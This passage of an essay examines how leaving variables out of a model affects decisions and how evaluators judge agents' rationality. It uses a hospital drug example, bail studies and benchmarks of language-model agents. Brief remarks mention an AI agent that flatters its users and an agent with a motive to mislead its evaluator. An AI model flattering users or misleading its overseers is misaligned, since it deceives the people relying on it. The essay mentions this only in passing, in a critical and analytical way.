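In a small trial, however, the hospital might do better by ignoring severity. Suppose it randomly assigns each drug to 10 mild and 10 severe cases. It can then use each group's results to choose a drug for that group, or compare the totals and give everyone the same drug.

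| Method | Chance of picking A (counting half of any ties) | Recoveries among the next 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Compare within each group | 73% for mild cases, 82% for severe | about 668 |
| Compare totals | 87% for everyone | about 680 |

The totals lead to better choices even though they predict individual recoveries badly. Drug A cures 90% of mild cases and 50% of severe ones, so an estimate of 70% is wrong by 20 points for every patient. But A is the better drug for both groups, and the totals combine the evidence from both. The totals would lose this advantage if A also caused the lasting tremor described earlier, because the best drug would then depend on severity.

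### Leaving a variable out of a series of decisions

An agent that makes several decisions in a row must consider how each one affects the next. Researchers in reinforcement learning, who build programs that learn from rewards, use the term "state abstraction" for treating different situations as one. In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman compared several conditions under which an agent might do this safely. Most of them concern an action's value, meaning the total reward an agent can expect if it takes the action now and makes the best choices afterwards:

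Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (the highest Q available in s′)

R is the immediate reward for taking action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows. Suppose two situations differ only in the variable that the agent wants to drop. They might be alike in any of these ways, from the most demanding to the least:

- Same dynamics and rewards: every action brings the same immediate reward and the same chances of what happens next. The colour of a patient's folder is like this.
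- Same action values: every action has the same total value, though the details may differ. Some patients might get most of the benefit of a treatment this week and others next week.
- Same best action: the values differ, but the same action is best in both situations.

In the original example, severity meets only the condition that the best action is the same at every level of severity. That is enough for an agent that already knows the best policy and only has to carry it out, but not for one that has to work the policy out.

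To see why, suppose the hospital can give patients early care before it chooses a drug. Early care turns half of the severe cases into mild ones, but its drawbacks are equivalent to a 5-point loss in the chance of recovery. Without early care, half of the patients have severe cases, and drug A cures 70% overall. With it, only a quarter do, and A cures 80%. After subtracting the drawbacks, early care is worth 0.75 per patient, compared with 0.70 without it. But an agent that represents every patient simply as "waiting for a drug" assigns them all the same value, whether or not they had early care. It therefore skips early care, because it counts the 5-point loss but not the benefit.

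The best policy is to give everyone early care and then drug A. A nurse could follow it without knowing how ill anyone was, so the instructions can omit severity, but the model the hospital uses to write them must include it. An agent whose model omits severity might still discover that early care helps by comparing the final results of whole courses of treatment. If mild and severe cases had the same action values, the model could omit severity too, because one value would be correct for both.

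As with the conditions for a safe small world, only someone who knows how the variable works can check whether any of this holds.

### Standards for limited agents

In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that a theory of rational choice should fit the information and computing power that real organisms have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he pointed out that a player working out a perfect game of chess would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon later used "procedural rationality" to mean how well a way of deciding balances the quality of its decisions against the effort they take.

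Simon's best-known procedure is satisficing, which means going through the options until one is good enough. Suppose the hospital's agent looks for a drug that cures at least 65% of patients. It accepts B, because the records show 70%. If it also watches its own patients, it will see B cure only 55%, resume its search, and settle on A. It would have stayed with B if the target were 50%, and never settled on either drug if it were 75%. Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, objects that choosing the target and which options to look at is a decision problem that may be no easier than the original.

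An agent could instead calculate how much thinking a decision deserves, but that calculation takes effort too. Tash discusses an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, in which an agent bets on which of two products of binary numbers is larger. The agent can multiply or guess. To decide whether to multiply, it has to compare the work of multiplying with the likely loss from a bad guess. Tash thinks that the rule for making this comparison is more complicated than either multiplying or guessing, and that choosing the rule is harder still.

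Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid this regress by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine M if, among all the programs that M can run, it has the highest value of

Σ p(E) × V(program, M, E)

Here E is an environment the program might face, p(E) is its probability, and V is the value of what happens when the program runs on M in that environment. Slow thinking automatically lowers the score. For example, a chess program that would find the perfect move only after its time ran out loses the game.

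One of their examples has three decision rules and a deadline that is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. If no rule has finished by then, the agent gets nothing. The last column below is for a machine that runs twice as fast.

| | Quality of decision | Seconds needed | Expected score | Expected score on the faster machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
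| Rule 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Rule 3 | 0.7 | 7 | 0.21 | 0.455 |

On the slower machine, rule 3 makes the best decisions but finishes too rarely, so rule 2 scores higher. On the faster machine, rule 3 scores highest. If rule 3 makes better decisions because it consults more variables, then leaving those variables out is rational only on the slower machine. Running several rules in turn does no better than running one in this example, but Russell and Subramanian found that in a simulated mail-sorting machine, the best sequence of rules beat the best single rule by about 7%.

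An agent can be bounded-optimal without having any reason for its choices. In the original hospital, no program can cure more patients than one that always gives A, so the rule that picks the first drug in the alphabet is bounded-optimal there. Bounded optimality averages over environments, so the verdict depends on which ones we include. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent and part of the designer's problem.

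Psychologists often use a related standard called resource rationality, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020. Roughly, an agent should use the procedure whose results are worth most after subtracting the value of the resources it uses. In the version of the hospital where A causes a tremor, suppose that asking a doctor which drug they would choose uses resources worth as much as 0.5 points in the chance of recovery, and that testing for severity uses resources worth as much as 2 points.

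| Procedure | Value per patient | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the same drug | 0.550 | 0 | 0.550 |
| Ask the doctor and follow the answer | 0.565 | 0.005 | 0.560 |
| Test for severity | 0.575 | 0.020 | 0.555 |

It is rational here to leave severity unmeasured and ask the doctor, unless someone can reduce the penalty for testing to below 1.5 points. But to work this out, someone had to know roughly what effect severity has. The original agent never considered the penalty for learning about severity, so it didn't leave severity out to avoid that penalty.

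Resource rationality can also be too weak a standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when people don't behave as this sort of analysis predicts, a common response is to change the assumed goal or constraints. An analyst who is free to add constraints can make almost any omission look rational, so we need evidence for them from outside the behaviour they are meant to explain.

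### Can an agent do better by knowing less?

Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists argue that simple rules can beat complicated ones even when thinking takes no time or effort. They judge a rule by how well it suits its environment, and they call this fit ecological rationality. For example, a rule of picking insects off leaves will serve a bird well where few insects fly, but badly where most do.

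The best evidence for simple rules comes from prediction contests. Ordinary linear regression gives each clue the weight that best fits past data. A rule called tallying counts the clues for and against, and another called take-the-best uses only the most reliable clue that distinguishes the options and ignores the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both have predicted new cases better than regression on many data sets, particularly when there were few past cases to learn from. In an earlier example, the psychologist Robyn Dawes predicted whether couples were happily married by checking whether they made love more often than they argued. This was true of 28 of 30 happy couples and none of 12 unhappy ones.

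The pooled estimate shows how this can happen. An agent that learns every weight from little data will partly learn noise, which a rule with fixed weights can't do. But the contests don't show that ignoring information is the best an agent can do. If the true recovery rates in the clinic with 25 patients in each age group differ by 14 points, separate estimates and a pooled one both miss by about 10 points on average. An estimate halfway between the two, which keeps age in the model but gives it less influence, misses by less than 9.

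In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good argued more generally that an agent that maximises expected utility can't expect to lose by looking at free evidence before it decides, since it could always look and then choose as it would have anyway. By this argument, regression does badly on small samples because it uses the clues badly. Exceptions include games, where an agent may suffer because others know what it has learned, and the maxmin agent described earlier, which would pay to prevent a laboratory test. Good's result also concerns what the agent expects by its own probabilities, which may be wrong.

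An agent also needs information to know when to use a simple rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a comparison in which at least one simple rule did well on almost every data set, but no single rule did well on all of them. The case for simple rules doesn't justify leaving out a confounder, because that error doesn't come from a shortage of data.

### Learning without a true hypothesis

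Some relevant variables take too much computation to include, even for an agent that has all the information. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.6 or a bet that pays the value of a very remote binary digit of π, either 0 or 1. Bayesian theory requires the agent to compute the digit. If that is impossible in practice, it seems rational to treat the digit like a coin toss and take the 0.6.

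Oesterheld and Demski, in the work on bounded inductive rationality they did with Vincent Conitzer, explain how an agent could learn to do this over a long series of decisions. In their theory, a hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option for each decision and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent also makes its own estimate of the reward each time. It has to meet two requirements:

- No overestimation: in the long run, the average of (estimate − reward) must not stay above zero.
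- Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the sum of (reward − promise) over those tests falls without limit.

In the hospital, one hypothesis might be "give A and expect to cure 65% of patients". An agent that keeps giving B cures 55%, so it can't go on estimating more than that. Because the hypothesis predicts a higher rate, the agent must keep testing it. A actually cures 70% of patients, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis forever. From some point on, its estimates must be at least 65%, and it can only justify them by giving A to most patients.

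Under the two requirements, no hypothesis has to be true. The hypothesis "give A and expect 65%" is wrong about A's recovery rate and leaves out severity, but an agent that tests it will cure more patients. The theory would also correct the agent that always flattered its users, provided that one of the agent's hypotheses was "be honest and expect 75% approval". *Novel Predictions for Boundedly Rational Agents* addresses the same difficulty, that a limited agent may not have considered the true theory, but uses a Bayesian approach to study when such an agent's beliefs will still be accurate enough.

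Oesterheld and Demski prove that such agents can exist by building one around an auction:

1. For each decision, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward.
3. Hypotheses that promise too much lose money and can no longer bid high.
4. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that it can eventually bid again.

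The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which limits how much the agent can lose by following bad recommendations. The agent needs somewhat more computing power than its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, always recommend a different option, and predict the maximum reward for it without ever being tested.

The guarantees concern only the long run. An agent could give B to its first million patients and still meet both requirements. It would also have to keep trying a useless drug if some hypothesis kept predicting that the drug cured everyone, though it could do so less and less often. The agent considers only the reward from the current decision, so it could overlook the benefits of early care if it treated early care and the choice of drug as separate decisions. Bounded optimality is far harder to achieve, but under it a million early mistakes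 would count against the agent.

### Who answers for the omission?

Someone also has to choose which hypotheses the agent will consider. Tash argues that this is true of every limited agent. Even if one part of a program controls how the rest of it thinks, that part has to ignore some details, and someone must decide which. Tash concludes that rationality is a property of the relationship between an agent and its designer, because the agent just runs a procedure and only the designer's choice of that procedure over others can be rational or irrational. To judge the designer, an outsider has to treat the designer as another agent and examine what they took for granted.

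On this view, the designers of the hospital's program were at fault. Suppose they knew that in three out of ten similar hospitals, a missing variable had reversed the ranking of the drugs. A reversal like the one here loses 150 recoveries per 1,000 patients, so finding the variable beforehand would add an average of 45 recoveries per 1,000 patients. If they could have got the severity data by spending a day phoning the ward, they should have. The program couldn't phone anyone, and it treated 70% as an exact figure because its designers wrote a rule that made it do so.

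Tash goes too far in claiming that no agent can apply a standard of rationality to itself. Savage noticed that his own answers to Allais's puzzle were inconsistent and corrected one without an outsider's help. An agent that knows all four recovery rates and still prescribes B could find its mistake in the same way. Tash's claim is more convincing for omitted variables, because an agent's model and results may contain no sign that one is missing.

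It can also be unclear who the designer is. Tash allows that one part of a program can be the designer of another part. Suppose the hospital's program could search the patient database and decide which columns to use. If it ignored the severity column, we could fairly criticise the part that chose the columns. But if we ask why that part chose so badly, we are treating it as an agent too, and we have to look at the choices of the people who built it. Tash thinks that it is normally people who are committed to doing the job properly, and that they use the machine to do it.

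In practice, we can ask who could have included the variable and how hard that would have been. If the programmers deleted severity because it didn't change which drug was best, they are to blame, since the program still needed it to interpret the records. If the doctors could see how ill their patients were but the hospital never recorded it, the hospital shares the blame. If a common painkiller blocks drug A and nobody had reason to suspect it, the omission may be nobody's fault.

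Careful programmers could still miss the problem if they tested the program in the usual way, by holding back some of the old records and checking its predictions against them. The program would correctly predict that 58% of the patients on A and 70% of the patients on B in those records had recovered.

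## Can an evaluator who lacks a variable mistake a rational agent for an irrational one?

In most of the cases so far, an outsider knew about a variable that the agent's model left out. But evaluators use models too, and if an evaluator's model omits something the agent knows, a good decision can look like a mistake.

Suppose that, in the variation where drug A causes a lasting tremor as bad as a 15-point loss in the chance of recovery, the agent knows about the tremor, the four true recovery rates and how ill each patient is. It follows the best policy, which is to give A to severe cases and B to mild ones. This policy is worth 0.575 per patient, compared with 0.55 for giving everyone the same drug.

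An evaluator now reviews the agent's results using data on drugs and recoveries but not on severity or side effects. In these data, 50% of the patients who took A recovered, compared with 80% of those who took B. The evaluator concludes that the agent is irrational because it keeps giving A to half its patients. Making the same mistake as the original agent, the evaluator expects recoveries to rise from 650 per 1,000 patients to 800 if everyone takes B. They would actually fall to 550.

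Filling only one of the gaps in the evaluator's knowledge doesn't fix the verdict.

| What the evaluator has | Value of A | Value of B | What the evaluator thinks the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's results, recoveries only | 0.50 | 0.80 | Give everyone B |
| The agent's results, with the tremor | 0.35 | 0.80 | Give everyone B |
| True recovery rates by severity, without the tremor | 0.90 mild, 0.50 severe | 0.80 mild, 0.30 severe | Give everyone A |
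| A randomised trial with the tremor, without severity | 0.55 | 0.55 | Anything, since the drugs are equally good |
| True rates by severity, with the tremor | 0.75 mild, 0.35 severe | 0.80 mild, 0.30 severe | What it is doing |

Learning about the tremor alone makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. Learning the true rates by severity alone makes the agent seem to prescribe B too often, rather than A too often. The evaluator with the trial finds no fault with the agent, but would also see no harm in replacing it with a coin toss, even though that would lose the equivalent of 25 recoveries per 1,000 patients.

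### Judges and bail

Researchers run into this problem when they judge human experts. New York City judges decide whether to release defendants or detain them until trial, and they are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared these decisions with an algorithm's, using about 758,000 cases from 2008 to 2013. The algorithm predicted each defendant's risk from information such as the current charge and prior record. In their simulations, releasing people by predicted risk cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more missed court dates.

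Kleinberg and colleagues pointed out two problems with concluding from this comparison that judges predict badly. First, we know the outcome only for defendants whom a judge released. If the algorithm would release someone the judge detained, nobody knows whether that person would have come back to court. The judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the files.

They dealt with this partly by relying on cases reaching judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants and a strict one 80%. The researchers can have the algorithm pick the riskiest people the lenient judge released and count them as detained, until only 80% of the original group remain free. They know how everyone who remains behaved, so they can compare this group with the people the strict judge released. This method can test the algorithm only on whom else to detain, not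 on whom else to release.

The other problem is that judges may care about outcomes the algorithm doesn't predict, which Kleinberg and colleagues called omitted payoffs. A judge might detain someone who is likely to return to court but also likely to hurt somebody first. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several such concerns, including violent crime and racial disparities, and found that the algorithm could improve on these too. But they could check only the concerns they had thought of and had data on.

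The hospital's evaluator faces both problems. Nobody saw how the severe cases would have done on B, and the tremor is an omitted payoff.

### Testing for mistakes when some information is hidden

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, a draft of a 2024 *Quarterly Journal of Economics* article, Rambachan (2022) asks what it would take to show that a decision maker predicts badly when we don't know everything they saw or wanted. The test allows judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial to have any private information. It also allows them to differ in how bad they think it is to release someone who then misses court, compared with detaining someone who would have turned up.

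A judge who weighs these two errors sensibly has a threshold, and detains people whose risk is above it. So if the judge's predictions are accurate, the following must hold among defendants for whom the threshold is the same:

highest rate of missed court dates in any released group ≤ lowest ceiling on that rate in any detained group

The ceiling is the highest rate that the detained people could have had, and it comes from other judges' decisions. Here is an invented example:

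1. Lenient judges release 90% of defendants with clean records, and 20% of those released miss court. That is 18% of the whole group. Nobody knows about the other 10%, so the rate for the group is between 18% and 28%.
2. A strict judge, who sees the same kind of defendants, releases 60% of this group, and 15% of those miss court. That accounts for 9% of the group.
3. The 40% she detained must make up the rest, between 9% and 19% of the group. At most 19/40 of them, or 47.5%, would have missed court.
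4. The same judge also releases some people with bad records, and 55% of them miss court.

She released all of those people with bad records, so her threshold must be at least 55%. She detained all of those with clean records, so it must also be at most 47.5%. No threshold can be both, so she has ranked some defendants in the wrong order, whatever she noticed in the courtroom.

The argument needs two assumptions. The first specifies which of a defendant's characteristics can change the judge's threshold. For example, a judge might be harsher to one race or more lenient to the young, while missed court dates matter only as evidence of risk. The second sets some limit on how the detained defendants would have behaved if released, such as the limit that random assignment provides.

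Rambachan proves that dropping either assumption can make every judge look rational. If any characteristic can change the threshold, the decisions of the judge in the example can be explained by one threshold for people with clean records and another for people with bad ones, provided the missing outcomes leave room for her to have useful private information. If nothing limits how the detained defendants might have behaved, perhaps all of them would have missed court and the judge could tell.

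Rambachan applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, about 243,000 in total. A model trained on other judges' cases sorted defendants into ten levels of risk. A judge failed if released defendants in the riskier half missed court more often than detained defendants in the safer half could have if released. After a correction for testing many judges at once, between five and eight of the 25 failed, depending on which characteristics could change the threshold. Their decisions suggested that they paid too little attention to the difference between the safest defendants and the riskiest.

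Rambachan describes this as at least 20% of judges in New York City, but that goes beyond the test, which covered only the 25 busiest of 265 judges. A judge can also fail the test because the researcher's first assumption is wrong. If she is reluctant to jail people with young children, and those parents tend to have worse records, the test results may make her mercy look like bad prediction.

The results still don't support replacing the judges altogether. Letting an algorithm decide only the extreme cases, where these judges went wrong, did at least as well as the judges and up to 20% better on a measure combining missed court dates and detentions. Letting it decide every case did up to 25% worse than the judges under some weightings of the two. The judges may have known something useful about ordinary defendants, although the measure also relies on worst-case assumptions about people whose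 behaviour after release was never observed.

In the hospital example, a wrong assumption about what the agent cares about can make a rational agent look irrational. Suppose the evaluator knows the true recovery rates by severity and assumes that only recovery matters. The agent gives B to all mild cases and 80% recover, but 90% would have recovered with A. Private information can't explain this choice, because an agent that knew more about each patient could still have given them all A. The evaluator can therefore rule out every explanation based on hidden information and still be wrong to call the agent irrational, because the model leaves out the tremor.

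### Why choices don't reveal beliefs and goals

What an agent believes is hard to separate from what it wants because the two can compensate for each other. Suppose a judge detains everyone whose true risk of missing court is above one in three. She might predict accurately and think a missed court date twice as bad as a needless detention. But she would make the same decisions if she thought the two errors equally bad and overestimated everyone's odds of missing court by a factor of two.

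Comparing groups helps if we can assume that she weighs the two errors against each other in the same way for both groups. Suppose she detains people with clean records when their risk is above one in three, but people with bad records only when it is above one in two. Then the ratio of her perceived odds to the true odds must be twice as high for the first group as for the second. Rambachan uses comparisons like this to study how judges' beliefs are distorted. They show only the relative distortion, so she might be right about clean records and underestimate the risk for bad ones, or overestimate the risk for clean records and be right about bad ones.

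At least three different agents would treat the hospital's patients the same way, giving A to severe cases and B to mild ones.

| | What it believes about mild cases | What it cares about |
|---|---|---|
| The agent described above | A cures 90%, B cures 80% | Recovery and avoiding the tremor |
| A misinformed agent | A cures 75%, B cures 80% | Recovery only |
| An imitator | Nothing in particular | Doing what most of the old doctors did |

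An observer who saw only their prescriptions couldn't tell the misinformed agent from the imitator, but the two would rate differently on the standard of evidence. The misinformed agent has a false belief that its data may not support, while the imitator needs no belief about the drugs.

Almost any series of choices is the best one for some combination of beliefs and goals. We can always suppose that the agent wanted to make exactly those choices, or that it didn't care what happened. For example, the academic who paid the dean $60 to end up with the original contract may have enjoyed the process of changing contracts. Calling an agent incoherent therefore depends on assumptions about what it could reasonably want, and an evaluator who omits a payoff has made a wrong assumption about this.

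### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

An evaluator may not need to know exactly what an agent believes if the agent's past behaviour is enough to predict what it will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far such prediction is possible. Their agent has a causal model of the world and picks the action with the highest expected utility under that model. The observer sees the information the agent acts on, its actions and how well they turn out, but not the model.

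Their key condition is grounding. An agent is grounded if its model correctly predicts the results of each decision it could make in the setting where the observer watched it. The model can still be wrong about other settings.

In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the result. The system knows that treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so it picks treatment 1. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to the same level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that give the same account of everything that has happened so far but different predictions for these new patients.

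| | Patients so far | New patients, by one model | New patients, by the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The agent could have either model, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

The observer can still limit the range of what the agent might believe about the two treatments. Among the patients so far, 40% already had the blood pressure that the second drug produces, so the drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half, which contributes 20 points to treatment 1's lead across the whole population. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at the new blood pressure, so they could add up to 60 points to the lead or take up to 60 away. The agent may therefore think that treatment 1 is anything from 40 points worse to 80 points better.

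If more of the past patients had had that blood pressure, the range would be narrower. Let s be their share, and suppose the treatments did equally well among them as before. Then the observer can be sure that the agent will choose treatment 1 if

0.5 × s − (1 − s) > 0

which means that s must be above two-thirds. An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when the new conditions were already common in the old ones.

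Bellot and colleagues also show how the range depends on what the observer knows. Watching a grounded agent in several settings can narrow it. If the agent's probabilities might be off by as much as 10 points, the range widens to between 55 points worse and 88 points better. It also widens if the agent is pursuing something other than recovery that usually goes along with it. If the observer knows only that blood pressure will work differently, but not how, they can't rule anything out from the agent's past behaviour.

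These results give the hospital's evaluator limited help. The original agent was wrong about how well the drugs work, so it isn't grounded and the exact bounds don't apply to it. The agent that knows about severity and the tremor is grounded, but the theorems require data on every option in every kind of situation, and this agent never gives A to mild cases. The theorems also require the observer to see the information the agent acts on, and this evaluator can't see severity. An evaluator would need to know quite a lot about an agent's model before using the agent's behaviour to put limits on the rest of the model.

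### One agent, two descriptions

Even complete knowledge of how an agent works might not settle whether it is rational. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz considers a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. The diner then notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which are similar to the Xi'an noodles but not as good, and now wants the Xi'an noodles. This seems irrational, because an option that the diner won't choose shouldn't reverse their preference between the other two.

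Aronowitz compares two explanations, adapted from the psychological literature so that they use the same mathematics and predict the same choices:

- On the structural account, the diner has a fixed and consistent ranking of dishes but can't see it clearly. Each attempt to consult it gives a noisy answer. Noticing that the Xi'an noodles easily beat the Lanzhou noodles is a hint that they must be rather good.
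- On the dispositional account, there is no hidden ranking. The diner's preferences just are the tendency to come up with one answer or another, and this tendency changes with the menu.

Our verdict on the same person depends on which part of them we call a preference. The structural diner has consistent preferences and does as well as anyone could with such poor access to them, but doesn't always choose what they prefer, while the dispositional diner is someone whose choices always follow their preferences, but whose preferences are inconsistent.

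Aronowitz doubts that a brain scan could settle whether someone's choices come from a hidden ranking or a tendency, because decision theory defines preferences by their role in choice and doesn't specify what they would look like inside a head. We would first need a rule for what counts as a stored preference. Simplicity helps only in extreme cases. A hidden ranking is the simpler explanation if someone's choices hardly ever vary, and a tendency is simpler if they vary wildly.

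The same question can arise about omitted variables. Suppose one part of the hospital's program reads severity from the doctors' notes but only half the time passes it on to the part that chooses drugs. If both parts belong to the agent, it has information about how ill its patients are and often fails to use it. If the part that reads the notes is an instrument outside the agent, the agent makes the best choices it can with incomplete data. An evaluator has to choose between these descriptions to judge whether the agent is rational, but not to predict its prescriptions.

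### Asking, inspecting and experimenting

The simplest way to find a missing variable is to ask the agent. If the hospital's agent can explain itself, it may tell the evaluator that A causes a tremor and that its mild cases don't need A enough to justify the risk. The evaluator can then check the patients' files for the tremor. An explanation is most useful as a suggestion of what to check, because the agent might be mistaken about its reasons or have a motive to mislead. Asking also won't reveal a variable that the agent's own model leaves out.

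Inspection can show whether the agent has the information. In an ordinary program, the evaluator can look for the line that reads the severity column. A neural network has no such line, so the evaluator has to find some internal pattern that changes with severity. Finding one doesn't show that the agent uses it, so the evaluator would also have to alter the pattern and see whether the prescription changes. By Aronowitz's argument, even this wouldn't establish which parts of the network are the agent's beliefs and which are its preferences.

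Experiments on the agent's surroundings can separate explanations that its ordinary behaviour can't. The evaluator could invent patient files, which puts no real patient at risk, and change one thing at a time:

- If the file says "mild" instead of "severe" and the agent switches from A to B, it takes severity into account.
- If the file says that a new treatment reduces the tremor to the equivalent of a 5-point loss, the agent that cares about the tremor will start giving A to mild cases too. The misinformed agent and the imitator won't.
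- If the evaluator raises A's stated recovery rate for mild cases little by little, the misinformed agent will switch to A once it passes 80%, while the agent that cares about the tremor will wait until it passes 95%.

The last experiment works only if the agent believes the figures. An agent that trusts its own experience more than the file might also wait until the stated rate is very high, even if it cares only about recovery. As with the judge, the evaluator could not then tell whether the agent's behavior came from its beliefs or its goals.

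The evaluator also has to think of a variable before changing it. Someone who had never considered side effects would vary only severity and the recovery rates. They would find that the agent prescribes A only when A has at least a 15-point advantage, and might well conclude that the agent is irrationally prejudiced against the drug.

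## What should a test of an AI agent's rationality measure?

Before testing an agent, an evaluator has to decide what to score. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Rationality in Language and Multimodal Agents*, a survey of agents that use language models, set out four requirements for a rational agent:

- Grounding: the agent bases its decisions on facts and doesn't make things up.
- Consistency: it doesn't contradict itself, and it gives the same answer when someone rewords the problem.
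- Indifference to irrelevant context: details with no bearing on the problem don't sway it.
- Ordered preferences: it can rank its options, and it picks the one it ranks highest.

They call these requirements necessary but not sufficient, and add that researchers lack good ways to measure them.

The hospital's agent could pass a test of all four. Its figures of 58% and 70% accurately summarise the records. It prescribes B whatever the wording of the request, ignores the colour of the patient's folder, and ranks B above A. It arguably fails on grounding, because 70% is not the true recovery rate for its own patients, but a test that only compared the agent's claims with its sources would not detect this.

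A test of whether an agent ignores irrelevant context could even reward it for leaving out severity. An evaluator who knows the four true recovery rates can see that A is better for both mild and severe cases, and might therefore list severity as a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. An agent that asked about severity before interpreting the records would then lose marks.

### Dividing up the loss

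The agent cures 55% of its patients, and A would have cured 70%. To explain this loss of 0.15 per patient, an evaluator can compare four policies by how well they do in the real world:

- V_full is the value of the best policy for someone who knows every relevant fact.
- V_obs is the value of the best policy that someone could have worked out from the agent's observations, including any it could have collected.
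- V_model is the value of the policy that the agent's own model recommends.
- V_actual is the value of what the agent did.

The total loss, V_full − V_actual, then has three parts:

- Unavoidable loss (V_full − V_obs): what no one with the agent's observations could have avoided.
- Modelling loss (V_obs − V_model): what a better model of the same observations would have gained.
- Execution loss (V_model − V_actual): what the agent lost by departing from its own model's best option.

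The hospital's agent has no execution loss, because it prescribes the drug its model favours. The rest depends on V_obs, which is harder to determine because the records alone don't show which drug is better. Guessing the other drug would have saved the patients, but nothing in the records supported that choice.

The evaluator therefore has to consider all the hospitals that might have produced such records. Suppose, as before, that a missing variable reverses the ranking in three out of ten of these hospitals. A is better by 15 points in those three, and B is better by 12 points in the other seven. Someone with only the records should prescribe B, which loses 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 per patient on average, whereas A would lose 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084. The whole 0.15 loss in our hospital, where the records are misleading, is therefore unavoidable. If more than 44% of such records were misleading, A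 would be the better choice and the whole 0.15 would be a modelling loss.

| What the agent had | Unavoidable loss | Modelling loss | Execution loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records only | 0.150 | 0 | 0 |
| The records, and the chance to run a trial on 100 of its next 1,000 patients | 0.016 | 0.134 | 0 |
| The records with a severity column, which it ignored | 0 | 0.150 | 0 |
| The four true rates, but it prescribed B anyway | 0 | 0 | 0.150 |

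All four agents cure 55% of their patients. The agent that could have run a trial has a modelling loss because, with a model that allowed for misleading records, it would have found that a trial was worthwhile. If a doctor had told the first agent that A mostly went to sicker patients, it would have had reason to suspect that the totals understated how well A works. Its loss would then be a modelling loss too, even without a trial.

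One part of the loss can also offset the other. Suppose a faulty copy of the agent favours B but gives A to half its patients by mistake. It cures 62.5% of them, so its execution loss is −0.075 and its total loss is half the original's. An evaluator who looked only at the total would prefer the faulty copy. To separate the parts, the evaluator has to find out what the agent's model recommends, for instance by asking the agent to forecast the result of each option. The *Epistemic Traps* experiments on flattery did not do this.

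### Noticing and revising

An agent can have a modelling loss because it never notices that its model is missing something, or because it notices and doesn't change the model. A test should distinguish between these two causes.

To test noticing, the evaluator leaves out a relevant variable, gives no hint, and checks whether the agent asks questions, investigates or reports a doubt. To test revising, the evaluator tells the agent what is missing, or shows it a result that contradicts its forecast, and checks whether its choices change. For example, the hospital's agent expects 70 of its first 100 patients to recover and sees about 55. The evaluator checks whether the agent questions its model and, if it doesn't, whether it switches to A once someone explains that A mostly went to severe cases.

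A test of whether an agent notices missing variables also needs cases where nothing is missing, such as records from a hospital that assigned its drugs by coin toss. If the agent demands a trial there too, its demands in other cases are not evidence that it noticed a missing variable. *LHAW* (2026), which describes a way to remove information from long tasks, says an agent should ask for information only when the answer is worth more than the interruption. It concludes that current agents have no robust way to do this or to recognise that information is missing.

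### Plans with a fact missing

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, divide up an agent's loss in a similar way. They gave language models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. The agent receives a request and some records, but a simulated operator holds other facts about the day, for example that one vehicle must be back by 10:00. The agent can question the operator before it submits a plan. The operator answers only questions about particular objects, so asking whether there are other constraints doesn't help. An optimal plan has a loss of 0, and a plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1.

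One test measures how much each hidden fact matters by the minimax regret of planning without knowing whether it holds. The regret is zero if one plan is best either way. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend unchanged, so its regret is zero. The true price of maltose changes the best blend, so it counts as relevant. Many relevant facts have a "twin", a similar-sounding fact with zero regret. In one task, vehicle 1's return deadline is relevant, and vehicle 2's return deadline is its twin. An agent that understands its problem should ask about relevant facts more often than about their twins.

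| | Loss when told every fact | Loss of first plan when it had to ask | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.03 | 0.60 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.06 | 0.80 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.26 | 0.82 | 5.9 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.6 |

The models planned fairly well with complete information, so most of the loss came from facts they hadn't learned. The three models that asked questions regularly learned 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the twins. On the large tasks that made up most of the hardest group, they didn't favour relevant facts at all.

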